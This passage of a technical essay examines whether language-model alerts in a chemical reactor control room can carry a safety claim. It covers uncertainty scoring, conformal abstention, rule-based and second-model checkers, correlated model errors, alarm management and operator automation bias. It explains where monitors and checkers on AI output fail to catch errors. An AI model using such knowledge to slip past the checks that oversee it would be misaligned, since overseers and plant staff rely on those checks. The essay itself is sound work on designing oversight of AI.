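Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* describes a different problem, in which an app misinterpreted a firefighters' training exercise and alerted residents of Frederick, Colorado, to a commercial fire. Kalai and colleagues use the term latent context for this kind of missing information, which nobody can recover from the input and the answer alone. The reactor's model would have the same problem if a technician tested the pressure sensor at 11 bar without making a note, because its alert could agree with every reading and still be false.

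These incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate. CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports around Longmont, Colorado, on one day in February 2026. Some were accurate and at least one was apparently false, but nobody checked them all.

### Semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, its guesses often vary. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, uses this variation as a warning sign. The software first asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, usually by having another model check whether each answer implies the other. "CV-3 is partly closed" and "valve CV-3 is not fully open" belong together despite their different wording. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

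*H* = −sum of *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

If five of ten answers give the valve as the cause, three give the pump and two give a sensor, *H* is about 1.03. If nine give the valve and one gives the pump, *H* is about 0.33, and if all ten give the same cause, it is zero. The software treats the answer as unreliable if *H* exceeds a chosen limit. When an alert has fixed fields, grouping the answers is simple because a program only has to count identical values.

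The method misses errors that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers identify the valve as the cause while the pump is failing, the entropy is zero and the alert looks reliable. The same happens if all ten omit the cooling flow. These are systematic failures, and asking the same model again cannot reveal them. The method can also raise a warning when the model is right, because some pressure rises have two plausible causes at first.

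### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose the limit for *H* using past cases with known answers, and give a guarantee about the next case. In conformal abstention, the software withholds an answer when its uncertainty score is too high.

The reactor team might start with 59 recorded or simulated pressure rises and calculate the model's entropy for each. For any limit λ, let *k*(λ) be the number of rises in which the entropy is no higher than λ and the diagnosis is wrong. These are the wrong diagnoses that the operator would see. Applying the rule for conformal risk control that Bedi and colleagues use, the team picks the largest λ for which

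(*k*(λ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of cases and α is the permitted risk. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next diagnosis is also wrong. With 59 cases and an α of 0.05, the limit may let through at most two wrong diagnoses.

The probability of showing a wrong diagnosis on the next rise is guaranteed to be at most α if the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this assumption. A real rise and 59 simulated ones satisfy it only if the simulator produces the same mix of rises as the plant, and a new feed mixture or sensor can suddenly break it.

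CARE uses the same principle to flag doubtful sentences instead of withholding the whole text. With a target of 15%, an average of 5.7% to 12.8% of documents still contained an unflagged hallucinated sentence. The guarantee applies to errors as GPT-5 labelled them, so it depends on the accuracy of those labels. For omissions, Bedi and colleagues found that adding a second filter after calibrating the first can invalidate the guarantee. A plant that calibrates its warnings and later hides some of them during busy periods could invalidate its guarantee in the same way.

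The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Bedi and colleagues state that theirs does not cover individual documents or subgroups. Suppose a group of similar plants calibrates on all alerts, and 20 of the next 1,000 concern dangerous rises. If the model shows a wrong diagnosis in all 20 and in ten of the others, its error rate is 3%, which still meets the guarantee if the limit is 5%.

Abstaining can also hide failures. If the model shows a wrong diagnosis in 3% of dangerous rises and withholds its diagnosis in another 10%, the operator lacks a correct one in 13%. Unless the fixed message that replaces a withheld diagnosis is enough to prompt the right action, all 13% count as failures, which is well above the model's limit of 0.05.

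The team can solve part of the problem by calibrating only on dangerous rises. With an α of 0.05, it needs at least 19 of them, because 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05. With only 19, the limit cannot let through any wrong diagnosis. The guarantee is still an average over all dangerous rises, so the team would need another 19 cases for each type of rise for which it wants a separate guarantee.

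## Checks and independent protection around the model

Semantic entropy and conformal abstention miss a mistake that the model makes every time. Catching it requires either a check outside the model that can reject the alert or separate protection that works whatever the alert recommends. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes several such architectures. ISO and IEC prefer a design that can tolerate a failure to one that relies only on better AI.

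### Four architectures

| Architecture | What goes in | What the check decides | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with switching | The model's input, internal signals or output | Whether the output may be unsafe | The model's output or a simpler fallback | The monitor misses the error, or the fallback comes too late |
| Supervision function | The plant's state and the proposed output | Whether the output is within safe limits | Only outputs within the limits | An output can be within the limits and still wrong |
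| Redundancy with diversity | The outputs of several models | Which output to accept | An agreed output or a warning of disagreement | The models make the same mistake |
| Statistical evaluation | Results of tests before use | Whether the error rate is acceptable | A confidence limit on the error rate | Real inputs differ from the tests |

In detection with switching, a check on the model's output can catch mistakes in familiar situations, whereas a check on its input can only show that a situation is unfamiliar. Internal signals, such as the model's confidence, are less dependable because classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The fallback can be a simpler controller or a power cut. For the reactor's adviser, it would be the fixed message with the current readings and the procedure.

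The switch to the fixed message must leave the operator time to act. Suppose the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar a minute, and the operator needs four minutes to control it before the trip acts at 12 bar. A usable message must appear by the time the pressure reaches 10 bar. If the model starts writing at 9 bar, the software has two minutes. Each draft takes 30 seconds and each check takes 15, so there is time for only two attempts, and the software should show the fixed message after the second rejection.

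A supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, restricts what the model can do. At the reactor, a conventional program could use the readings to determine which recommendations are allowed. Above 8.5 bar, for example, it might exclude "increase the feed" and "close the cooling valve" and let the model choose from the rest. If the limits are too tight, the model adds nothing to what the program already does.

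ISO and IEC also warn that limits based only on the current input are usually unsuitable for systems that respond slowly. The advice "Restore the feed" looks harmless at 8 bar but is dangerous if unreacted chemicals have built up in a cold vessel. The program would need the temperature and the recent feed history to detect this. Stronger methods from control theory calculate a region the system cannot leave while its inputs stay within set bounds. This guarantee is hard to apply to advice because the operator may do something that no message recommended.

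Redundancy can mean running one model several times or running different models. Repeating a calculation three times and taking a majority vote can correct a temporary hardware error, but not a gap in training. TR 5469 suggests addressing training gaps through diversity, with different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors or types of AI. A plant that buys two general-purpose language models usually cannot find out how much their training data overlaps.

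ISO and IEC allow the results of statistical evaluation to help justify class II and class III technology, even though such evaluation does not stop any individual alert. A class III model therefore has a slightly better chance of being justified than their classification table suggests, but the evidence has all the problems of test selection described earlier.

### Checks on the text of an alert

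The simplest protection is to limit what the model writes. In a fixed template, the model chooses only the type of message and the suspected equipment. A conventional program inserts the pressure, temperature and flow, so the model cannot invent a number. The program verifies each reading before inserting it, for example by comparing two sensors and confirming that both are still updating.

Rule checks cover the fields that the model still fills in. A program can look up an equipment tag such as CV-3 in the plant's register, confirm that each unit suits the measurement, and compare every value with its possible range. It would reject CV-33 if no such valve existed, but it would accept CV-4 when the fault was in CV-3.

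The team can also require each statement to link to a sensor reading or log entry. A program can confirm that the source exists, but confirming that it supports the statement is harder. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models that assess liver injury caused by drugs, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. At the reactor, the model could cite a note that somebody worked on CV-3 as evidence that the valve is closed.

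The table compares these measures against the deviations found in the hazard analysis.

| Measure | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Template with verified readings | Invented readings, wrong units, missing fields | Wrong diagnosis, or two sensors with the same error |
| Rules on tags, units and limits | Nonexistent equipment, impossible values, forbidden recommendations | A real but wrong valve |
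| Links to source data | Statements without a source | Overstated evidence, omitted facts |
| Abstention | Diagnoses on which the model's answers vary | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
| Conventional alarm | A missing or late alert, once a reading reaches the alarm limit | Danger below the limit, bad advice |

The checks on the text cannot catch an alert that the model never writes. Suppose the model fails on 5% of dangerous rises, writing nothing in 3% and something wrong in 2%. A perfect output check would reduce the failure rate only to 3%.

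To detect a missing alert, a conventional program needs a rule for when an alert is due, which makes the program itself an alarm. It could show the fixed message if the pressure has risen by more than 0.2 bar a minute for three minutes and no approved alert appears within 30 seconds. It would not detect a missing alert about a slower rise that only the readings and notes together could reveal, which is the case the plant wanted a language model for.

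Conventional alarms need to work independently of the model. The model should not be able to change their limits, lower their priority, silence them or cover them on the screen. If a supplier lets the model hide "nuisance alarms", the protection against missing alerts depends on the model.

### Checks that need the state of the plant

A rule is useful only if the checker has the information needed to apply it. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested this with typed commands to industrial controllers. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is allowed when a protective light beam is clear and forbidden when something interrupts it. The text is the same in both cases, so a checker that sees only the text and always gives the same answer must get one case wrong. Answering at random does no better on average.

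The researchers built 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They gave four language models the command alone, then added the rules, and finally the machine's state. A pair counted as correct only if the model allowed the safe command and denied the unsafe one.

| Model | Correct pairs, text only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
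| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without state came from chance variation between runs. Ordinary accuracy was misleading because the full set of 50 cases contained more unsafe cases than safe ones. Mistral Small denied everything and was right 33 times, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right 17 times, but neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones.

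Taukoor and colleagues also tried two content guardrails, which are models that flag harmful text. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. Neither model received any information about the machine, so the 12 flags do not show that Granite Guardian 3 identified the danger.

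A conventional program that applied the rules got all 50 cases right, but this is weak evidence because the same rules had supplied the correct answers. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, ran nothing on real or simulated equipment, and gave the models clean and complete state values. The models are also small, and a leading model of late 2026 might score much better when given the state, but even a better model could not replace a missing reading.

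The reactor's checker therefore needs current readings from a source the model cannot alter. It also needs to repeat its checks while the alert is on the screen, because "Restore the feed" might be correct when it passes the first check and dangerous two minutes later when the operator reads it.

### Errors that pass every rule

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful side effects, faces a similar problem. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* groups work by Hakim and colleagues, which it describes as a position-paper analysis, with research on guardrails and safer workflows. The review suggests that narrow tasks with verifiable answers, such as detecting labelling errors, may be easier to put into practice than fully autonomous reasoning. In such tasks, the language model works mainly as a classifier. An alert with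 fixed fields applies the same idea.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), a medical preprint, reports measured results for a rule-based supervisor. The supervisor checks a clinical model's output for correct format, compliance with limits on the model's authority, completeness, proper use of software tools, and consistent answers to equivalent inputs. It can return an output to the model for repair. If the supervisor cannot approve an output and "handoff" is switched on, a clinician deals with it and the user sees a deferral message. If handoff is switched off, the user receives the original output.

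The researchers tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios. At most 6% of the outputs shown to users broke a rule with handoff, compared with 0% to 50% without it, depending on the model. With handoff, the supervisor delivered more than 99% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs but fewer than half of Qwen 7B's. If the reactor's adviser used a model like Qwen 7B, the operator would mostly see the fallback message.

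Malformed output was especially hard to repair. Fewer than 10% of repairs succeeded for Qwen 7B, which often produced malformed output, compared with 75% to 96% for three models whose failures mainly involved authority or tool use. This is another reason not to rely on repairing the output when the pressure is rising.

In a larger test, Llama 3.1 70B answered 2,935 scenarios based on records from three hospital sites. Rule violations fell from 24.9% without supervision to zero with handoff. One emergency physician then reviewed 50 cases without knowing the supervisor's verdicts. Of the 30 outputs the supervisor had allowed, the physician judged five potentially harmful, including two potentially catastrophic ones. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug. None of the 20 intercepted outputs was harmful, but all lacked critical information.

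Wu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 7.3% to 33.6% for the rate of harmful allowed outputs, and another physician might have judged the cases differently. Even so, five harmful outputs can occur with zero violations, because the violation rate measures compliance with rules that were not designed to test medical reasoning. A reactor alert can likewise have a real valve number, correct units and a valid source, and still be harmful.

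### A second language model as checker

A second model can examine the meaning of an alert, which fixed rules mostly cannot. Suppose the first model is wrong in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker's misses are independent of the kinds of mistake the first model makes, wrong alerts pass in

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% of cases.

But if the two models share weaknesses, the checker may miss 60% of the errors that the first model actually makes:

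0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3% of cases.

A supplier could honestly advertise the 10% figure after testing the checker on errors from other sources, but the plant could learn little from it about this pair of models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

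This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a checker's miss rate. Another figure in the study allows a rough estimate of that rate. On the first leaderboard, when at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. Out of 100 such questions, the models would give the same wrong answer on 24 and both be wrong on 24/0.6 = 40. If they are equally accurate, each would be wrong on (100 + 40)/2 = 70. A checker that answers every question itself and compares the results would miss 24 of the first model's 70 errors, or about 34%. In the reactor example, 1.7% of alerts would then be wrong and pass the check.

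Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Based on their regression results, the rough miss rate rises to about 45% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buying from separate suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

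*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong.

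Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the official answers, which would make good models appear to fail together. Exam questions also differ from alerts, and a checker that looks for contradictions may do better than one that answers the question from scratch. The results are still a good reason to reject the multiplication that gave 0.5% until somebody has tested the pair together.

A plant could also have the software withhold a diagnosis unless all 15 models agree, which is more cautious than a majority vote. In the legal test, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, so a wrong answer could have passed this check on at most 1.6% of them. But the weakest model could then block any correct diagnosis by disagreeing.

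To support the 10% miss rate at 95% confidence, the team would need 29 independent errors by the first model, all caught by the checker. If the first model errs in one case in 20, collecting these errors would take about 580 varied scenarios. Testing the two models as a unit takes a similar effort, because a limit of 0.5% requires 598 tests in which no wrong alert passes. The team should also record how many correct alerts the checker rejects. If the checker rejects 5% of them, 1,000 alerts would produce about 48 mistaken rejections, alongside the 45 errors that an independent checker would catch.

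### What independence requires

Under IEC 61508, a designer can multiply the failure probabilities of two protective measures only if the chance of both failing together is low enough for the safety integrity the plant needs. In the 2010 edition, independent measures should work in different ways, use different technologies, and share no parts, services or maintenance procedures whose failure could disable both.

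Two language models usually do not meet several of these points. They use the same kind of technology, are trained on overlapping text, and at the reactor would receive the same shift notes. If a note wrongly reports that the cooling pump is running, both may base their output on that error. The same engineer may also edit both prompts on the same afternoon.

A small shared cause can use up the whole safety margin. In the plant without a usable relief valve, the trip fails on 1% of demands and the alert and operator on 10%, so independent failures coincide on 0.1%. Suppose 5% of the trip's failures come from a sensor that also feeds the alert. The chance that both fail is then

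0.01 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.00145.

With 0.1 demands a year, the vessel would burst 0.000145 times a year, 45% above the target. A separate sensor for the trip avoids this particular failure.

If the checker runs on the same computer as the model, the team has to show that the model cannot overwrite the checker's memory or use up its processor time. Otherwise, all the software on that computer, including the model, counts as safety-related. Running the checker on a separate computer is usually easier to justify.

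When a monitor itself uses AI, TR 5469 calls for the justification to include the monitor's independence from the main system. For redundant neural networks, ISO and IEC suggest arguing from verification and validation, using simulations to demonstrate that common-cause failures are absent. Simulation can reveal a shared failure but cannot show that none exists, so the claim is limited by the number and variety of tests.

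### When a simple checker can carry the safety claim

The reactor's designer can avoid most of these difficulties by making no safety claim for the model. A conventional alarm at 9 bar would prompt the operator to reduce the feed, and the trip would act at 12 bar. If the alarm and operator together fail on at most 10% of dangerous pressure rises, they meet the target without the model.

Bad advice from the model could still cause new rises, so the designer also needs a filter on its recommendations. If the alarm and operator fail on only 5% of the original rises, the limit on rises caused by advice is 0.005 a year, as calculated in the hazard analysis. The example there assumed 0.12 a year, so the filter would have to reduce the rate by a factor of 24. It could therefore miss at most about 4% of dangerous recommendations, which is a SIL 1 target.

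However, the 0.12 is a claim about the model, and supporting it from operation at 95% confidence would take about 25 years without a rise caused by advice. If the designer makes no such claim, they have to assume that any recommendation could be dangerous, so the filter must work every time the model gives advice. Its target is then at most 0.005 dangerous failures a year, the rate that fell in the SIL 2 band earlier. Doing without the claim therefore requires a better filter, but engineers know how to specify and verify a conventional program to that level.

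This works only if the filter can detect every dangerous recommendation. Free text makes that almost impossible, since "ease CV-3 back a little" may mean the same as "partly close CV-3". With fixed fields, the filter can compare each action with a list of those permitted in the current plant state. Each listed action must be safe whenever the filter allows it, even if the model recommends the wrong one. "Inspect the pump" would qualify if the operator has already reduced the feed and a colleague does the inspection. "Restore the feed" would qualify only if the program can verify that the vessel is warm and the cooling has recovered.

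The permitted list must also leave out any message that dismisses a conventional alarm, such as one that blames a faulty sensor.

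## The operator who receives the alert

Even an alert that passes every check reduces risk only if the operator acts on it. Suppliers of advisory software often also give the operator the job of rejecting wrong alerts. These jobs conflict because an operator who follows every alert at once will also follow the wrong ones, but stopping to question each alert may mean the operator is still checking readings when the trip acts.

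### What the operator has to do

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the operator as part of the protective function. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident consists of the sensors, the horn or screen that presents the alarm, the operator's response, and the valve or other equipment the operator uses. According to HPOG's briefing note *Alarm handling*, the operator should be able to see and hear the alarm in all conditions and quickly understand its cause and seriousness. They should also know what to do and in what order, have enough time to do it, and know when the situation is back to normal.

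The reactor's operator might miss a silent message while on the phone, or might read it and find that someone has to walk to the feed valve to close it.

When an alert comes from a language model, the operator must also be able to detect errors in it using information the model did not supply. For example, if the alert incorrectly lists the cooling pump as running, the operator could find the error by checking a flow gauge beside the alert, but not by rereading the alert.

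This check takes time. In the earlier example, the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute and a usable message had to appear by 10 bar. If the operator first spends two minutes comparing the alert with the gauges, the message has to appear by 9 bar, but the model only starts writing it then. The operator therefore has to reduce the feed first and check afterwards. Some of these reductions will be unnecessary, and each of those could cool the mixture too far.

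The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains that a system's level of automation determines how much the operator knows about its behaviour and how they can intervene. The same clause contains the warning, mentioned earlier, that human oversight may not reduce risk enough and can add risks. ISO and IEC support this warning with the icy-road example but give no measurements.

### What alarm management requires

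Process plants already have rules for signals that need a human response. The main international standard is IEC 62682, and the best-known guide is Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA). ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) quotes the standard's definition of an alarm, which covers malfunctions, process deviations and abnormal conditions "requiring a timely response". Normal events such as "pump stopped" should not be alarms.

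Engineers have to define the operator's response to an alert in advance. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, advises that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, EEMUA 191 calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant for alarms on which a plant relies for safety. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* points out that the operator also needs time to respond before the situation gets worse.

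HSE classes alarms that protect against major accidents as "highly managed", which means they need extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. CENELEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023), the European edition of IEC 62682, has separate provisions for testing these alarms and for refresher training on them. It also has a section on model-based alarming, so it seems to cover more than alarms triggered by one sensor passing a limit.

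EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* warns that the volume of alarms can itself cause failures by overloading operators. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and a system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. HPOG compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

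The table applies these requirements to the reactor.

| Requirement | Conventional alarm at 9 bar | Free-text alert |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that needs a timely response | Engineers decide this when they choose the limit | Some messages may only describe the plant |
| A defined response | "Reduce the feed" is in the written procedure | The model composes a recommendation each time |
| Truthful and understandable | Engineers review one short message | Nobody has seen the message before |
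| Enough time | Engineers calculate it from the limit | It depends on when the model raises the alert and how long the text is |
| Suitable priority | Engineers assign it | The wording may suggest a different urgency |
| A manageable rate | Engineers can estimate it from past readings | The team must measure it again after each prompt change |

The lack of a defined response is the most serious problem, because the plant cannot train operators to carry out an instruction that does not exist yet. Fixed fields would largely solve this. If the model can choose from only eight actions, engineers can write a procedure for each and operators can practise them. Any free text would then be background that the operator can read after acting.

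EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of Publication 191, separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts. A free-text message without a defined response fits better among those other categories. (EEMUA's "alert" is therefore a narrower term than the one used here.)

A language model could combine thirty related alarms into one message, making an upset easier to understand. But if the conventional alarms stay independent of the model, as they should, all thirty will still sound. Reducing the number of alarms is a separate task. ABB reports that a review at an Egyptian gas plant cut alarms from 400 to 8 every ten minutes and shutdowns from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led that work and is reporting its own results, and other changes may have contributed.

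### How often the operator fails

HSE's guidance gives no figure for an operator's reliability, but one can be estimated by dividing the response into steps. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* lists detection, diagnosis, planning and action as steps that plants should analyze against the time available. If an operator has an independent 5% chance of failing at each step, the whole response fails in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of demands. To keep the total below the 5% budgeted for the reactor's operator, the chance of failure at each step would have to be less than about 1.3%.

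HSE mentions the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which starts with a basic error probability for the type of task. The analyst then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. If a condition can multiply the probability by up to *M*, and the analyst judges that a proportion *A* of this effect applies, the factor is

(*M* − 1) × *A* + 1.

In an invented example, the basic probability is 0.02. Time pressure has an *M* of 11 and an *A* of 0.4, so its factor is 5. Conflicting readings have an *M* of 3 and an *A* of 0.5, so their factor is 2. The operator's error probability is then 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.20. Without the time pressure it would be 0.04, which is within the budget, so warning the operator earlier could help more than improving the wording of the warning.

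The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. If another analyst sets *A* for time pressure at 0.2, the result falls from 0.20 to 0.12. HSE cautions that such methods need experts to apply them and are subject to user error.

The reactor's target assumed that the model and the operator would each fail on 5% of demands. An operator who fails on 20% changes the result considerably:

Budgeted operator: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or about 10% of demands.

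Actual operator: 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24, or 24% of demands.

In the plant without a usable relief valve, the vessel would then burst 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.00024 times a year, 2.4 times the tolerable frequency. Improving the model cannot solve this, because even with a perfect model the operator's failure probability would be 0.20, twice the allowance for the model and operator together. The plant could test the trip every five months rather than once a year. This would lower the trip's failure probability from 0.01 to about 0.0042, just enough to meet the target. The calculation leaves out any pressure rises that bad advice causes.

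The team can also test the model and the operator together in a simulator. The team needs 29 independent runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the combination fails on less than 10% of demands. A combination that fails on 9.75% of demands would pass only about one time in twenty, so it has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. Operators who know they are being tested expect trouble, so the runs should come unannounced during long, uneventful training sessions. They should also involve many different operators.

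### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. At the reactor, closing the wrong valve on the model's recommendation would be a commission error, while overlooking a rising gauge reading because the screen shows no alert would be an omission error.

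*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
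|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In this experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust, and a reactor operator might see hundreds of correct alerts before the first wrong one. But the suggestions were simulated, and 30% of the later ones were wrong. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, which might leave its users less watchful for them.

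*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a 2025 randomized trial of advice from a language model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

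Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If the score averages all six cases and the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making it optional did not prevent the harm.

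The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison, in which wrong AI support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice. The review also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and that showing reasons for a recommendation does not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong ones. For the reactor, these findings are a reason to put independent readings beside the alert instead of a longer explanation inside it.

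Expertise may offer some protection. In a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training had a marked protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when a model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. That conflicts with the result from Pakistan, perhaps because the cases or the presentation of the advice differed. Expertise may protect reactor operators less, because they may never have seen a dangerous pressure rise, whereas radiologists see thousands of images.

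These studies all measure medical diagnoses rather than actions at a control panel, so their percentages should not be used in the reactor's calculation. Their results still make it unreasonable to assume that an operator will catch nearly every wrong alert. In one case from the hazard analysis, at most one wrong recommendation in 2,400 could be allowed to lead to danger, and an operator's judgement could not provide most of that protection.

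### Ignoring right advice

Operators can also learn to ignore a system that is often wrong, which is known as alarm fatigue. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when a plant has too many alarms during stable running, operators stop believing them and habitually ignore them. During an upset, they may abandon the alarms and look for the cause by other means.

When dangerous events are rare, false alerts can outnumber true warnings even if the false-alert rate is low. If the reactor's model gives one false alert a month and a dangerous rise happens once in ten years, the operator sees 120 false alerts for every true one. The adviser can keep the operator's trust only if most of its messages are useful for something else, such as correcting small deviations that would never have become dangerous.

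For this reason, the model that misses the fewest rises is not always the safest choice. Suppose a sensitive version misses 2% of dangerous rises but gives so many false alerts that the operator ignores or mishandles 15% of the true ones. A less sensitive version misses 5%, but the operator ignores or mishandles only 4% of the true alerts. Together with the operator, the sensitive version fails on 1 − 0.98 × 0.85 = 16.7% of demands, and the less sensitive version fails on 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%. Only the less sensitive version meets the 10% limit, but a team that tested the models without operators would choose the sensitive one.

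People may fail to benefit from good advice even without a history of false alarms. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of 50 US physicians access to a language model and the others only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

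### When advice helps

Other results are more favourable. In the study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

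In the Columbia study, explanations from a model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations help on average when the model is right more than about 62% of the time (21/(13 + 21)). Most useful models would exceed that threshold, but the average gives a decision on a quiet night the same weight as one during a fast pressure rise.

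In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, patients in some groups used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the specialists' notes in those groups from notes written without the chatbot. The researchers overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians who copied it would have written much the same notes as physicians who worked alone.

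### Helping the operator judge an alert

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to help physicians notice errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

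The result is encouraging, but the interval extends down to a very small benefit, and the trial could not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from the effect of the traffic light. The rating also depends on other language models, which may be wrong in the same cases as the adviser. A green light on a wrong alert could make the operator trust that alert more. At the reactor, a conventional program could set the light by comparing the alert with independent readings, and show amber whenever it cannot check the diagnosis.

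Another option is to show the operator the readings first and display the model's diagnosis only after the operator has selected a likely cause. The operator's first judgement would then not depend on the model, and a disagreement would prompt a second look. Qazi and colleagues did not test this order in either of their trials. The operator must also already know that something is wrong, so this order cannot work when the model is the only alarm. If a conventional alarm sounds at 9 bar, the operator could reduce the feed, record a likely cause, and then read the model's explanation.

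The plant can use the design of these trials in its own simulator training. Instructors could mix correct alerts with wrong ones, include some pressure rises without any alert, and record how often operators follow a wrong alert, ignore a correct one, or miss a rise that the model also missed. Operators should repeat these sessions after months of working with the adviser, because a test in the first week cannot reveal habits that develop later.

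## Whether a safety case for generated alerts can succeed

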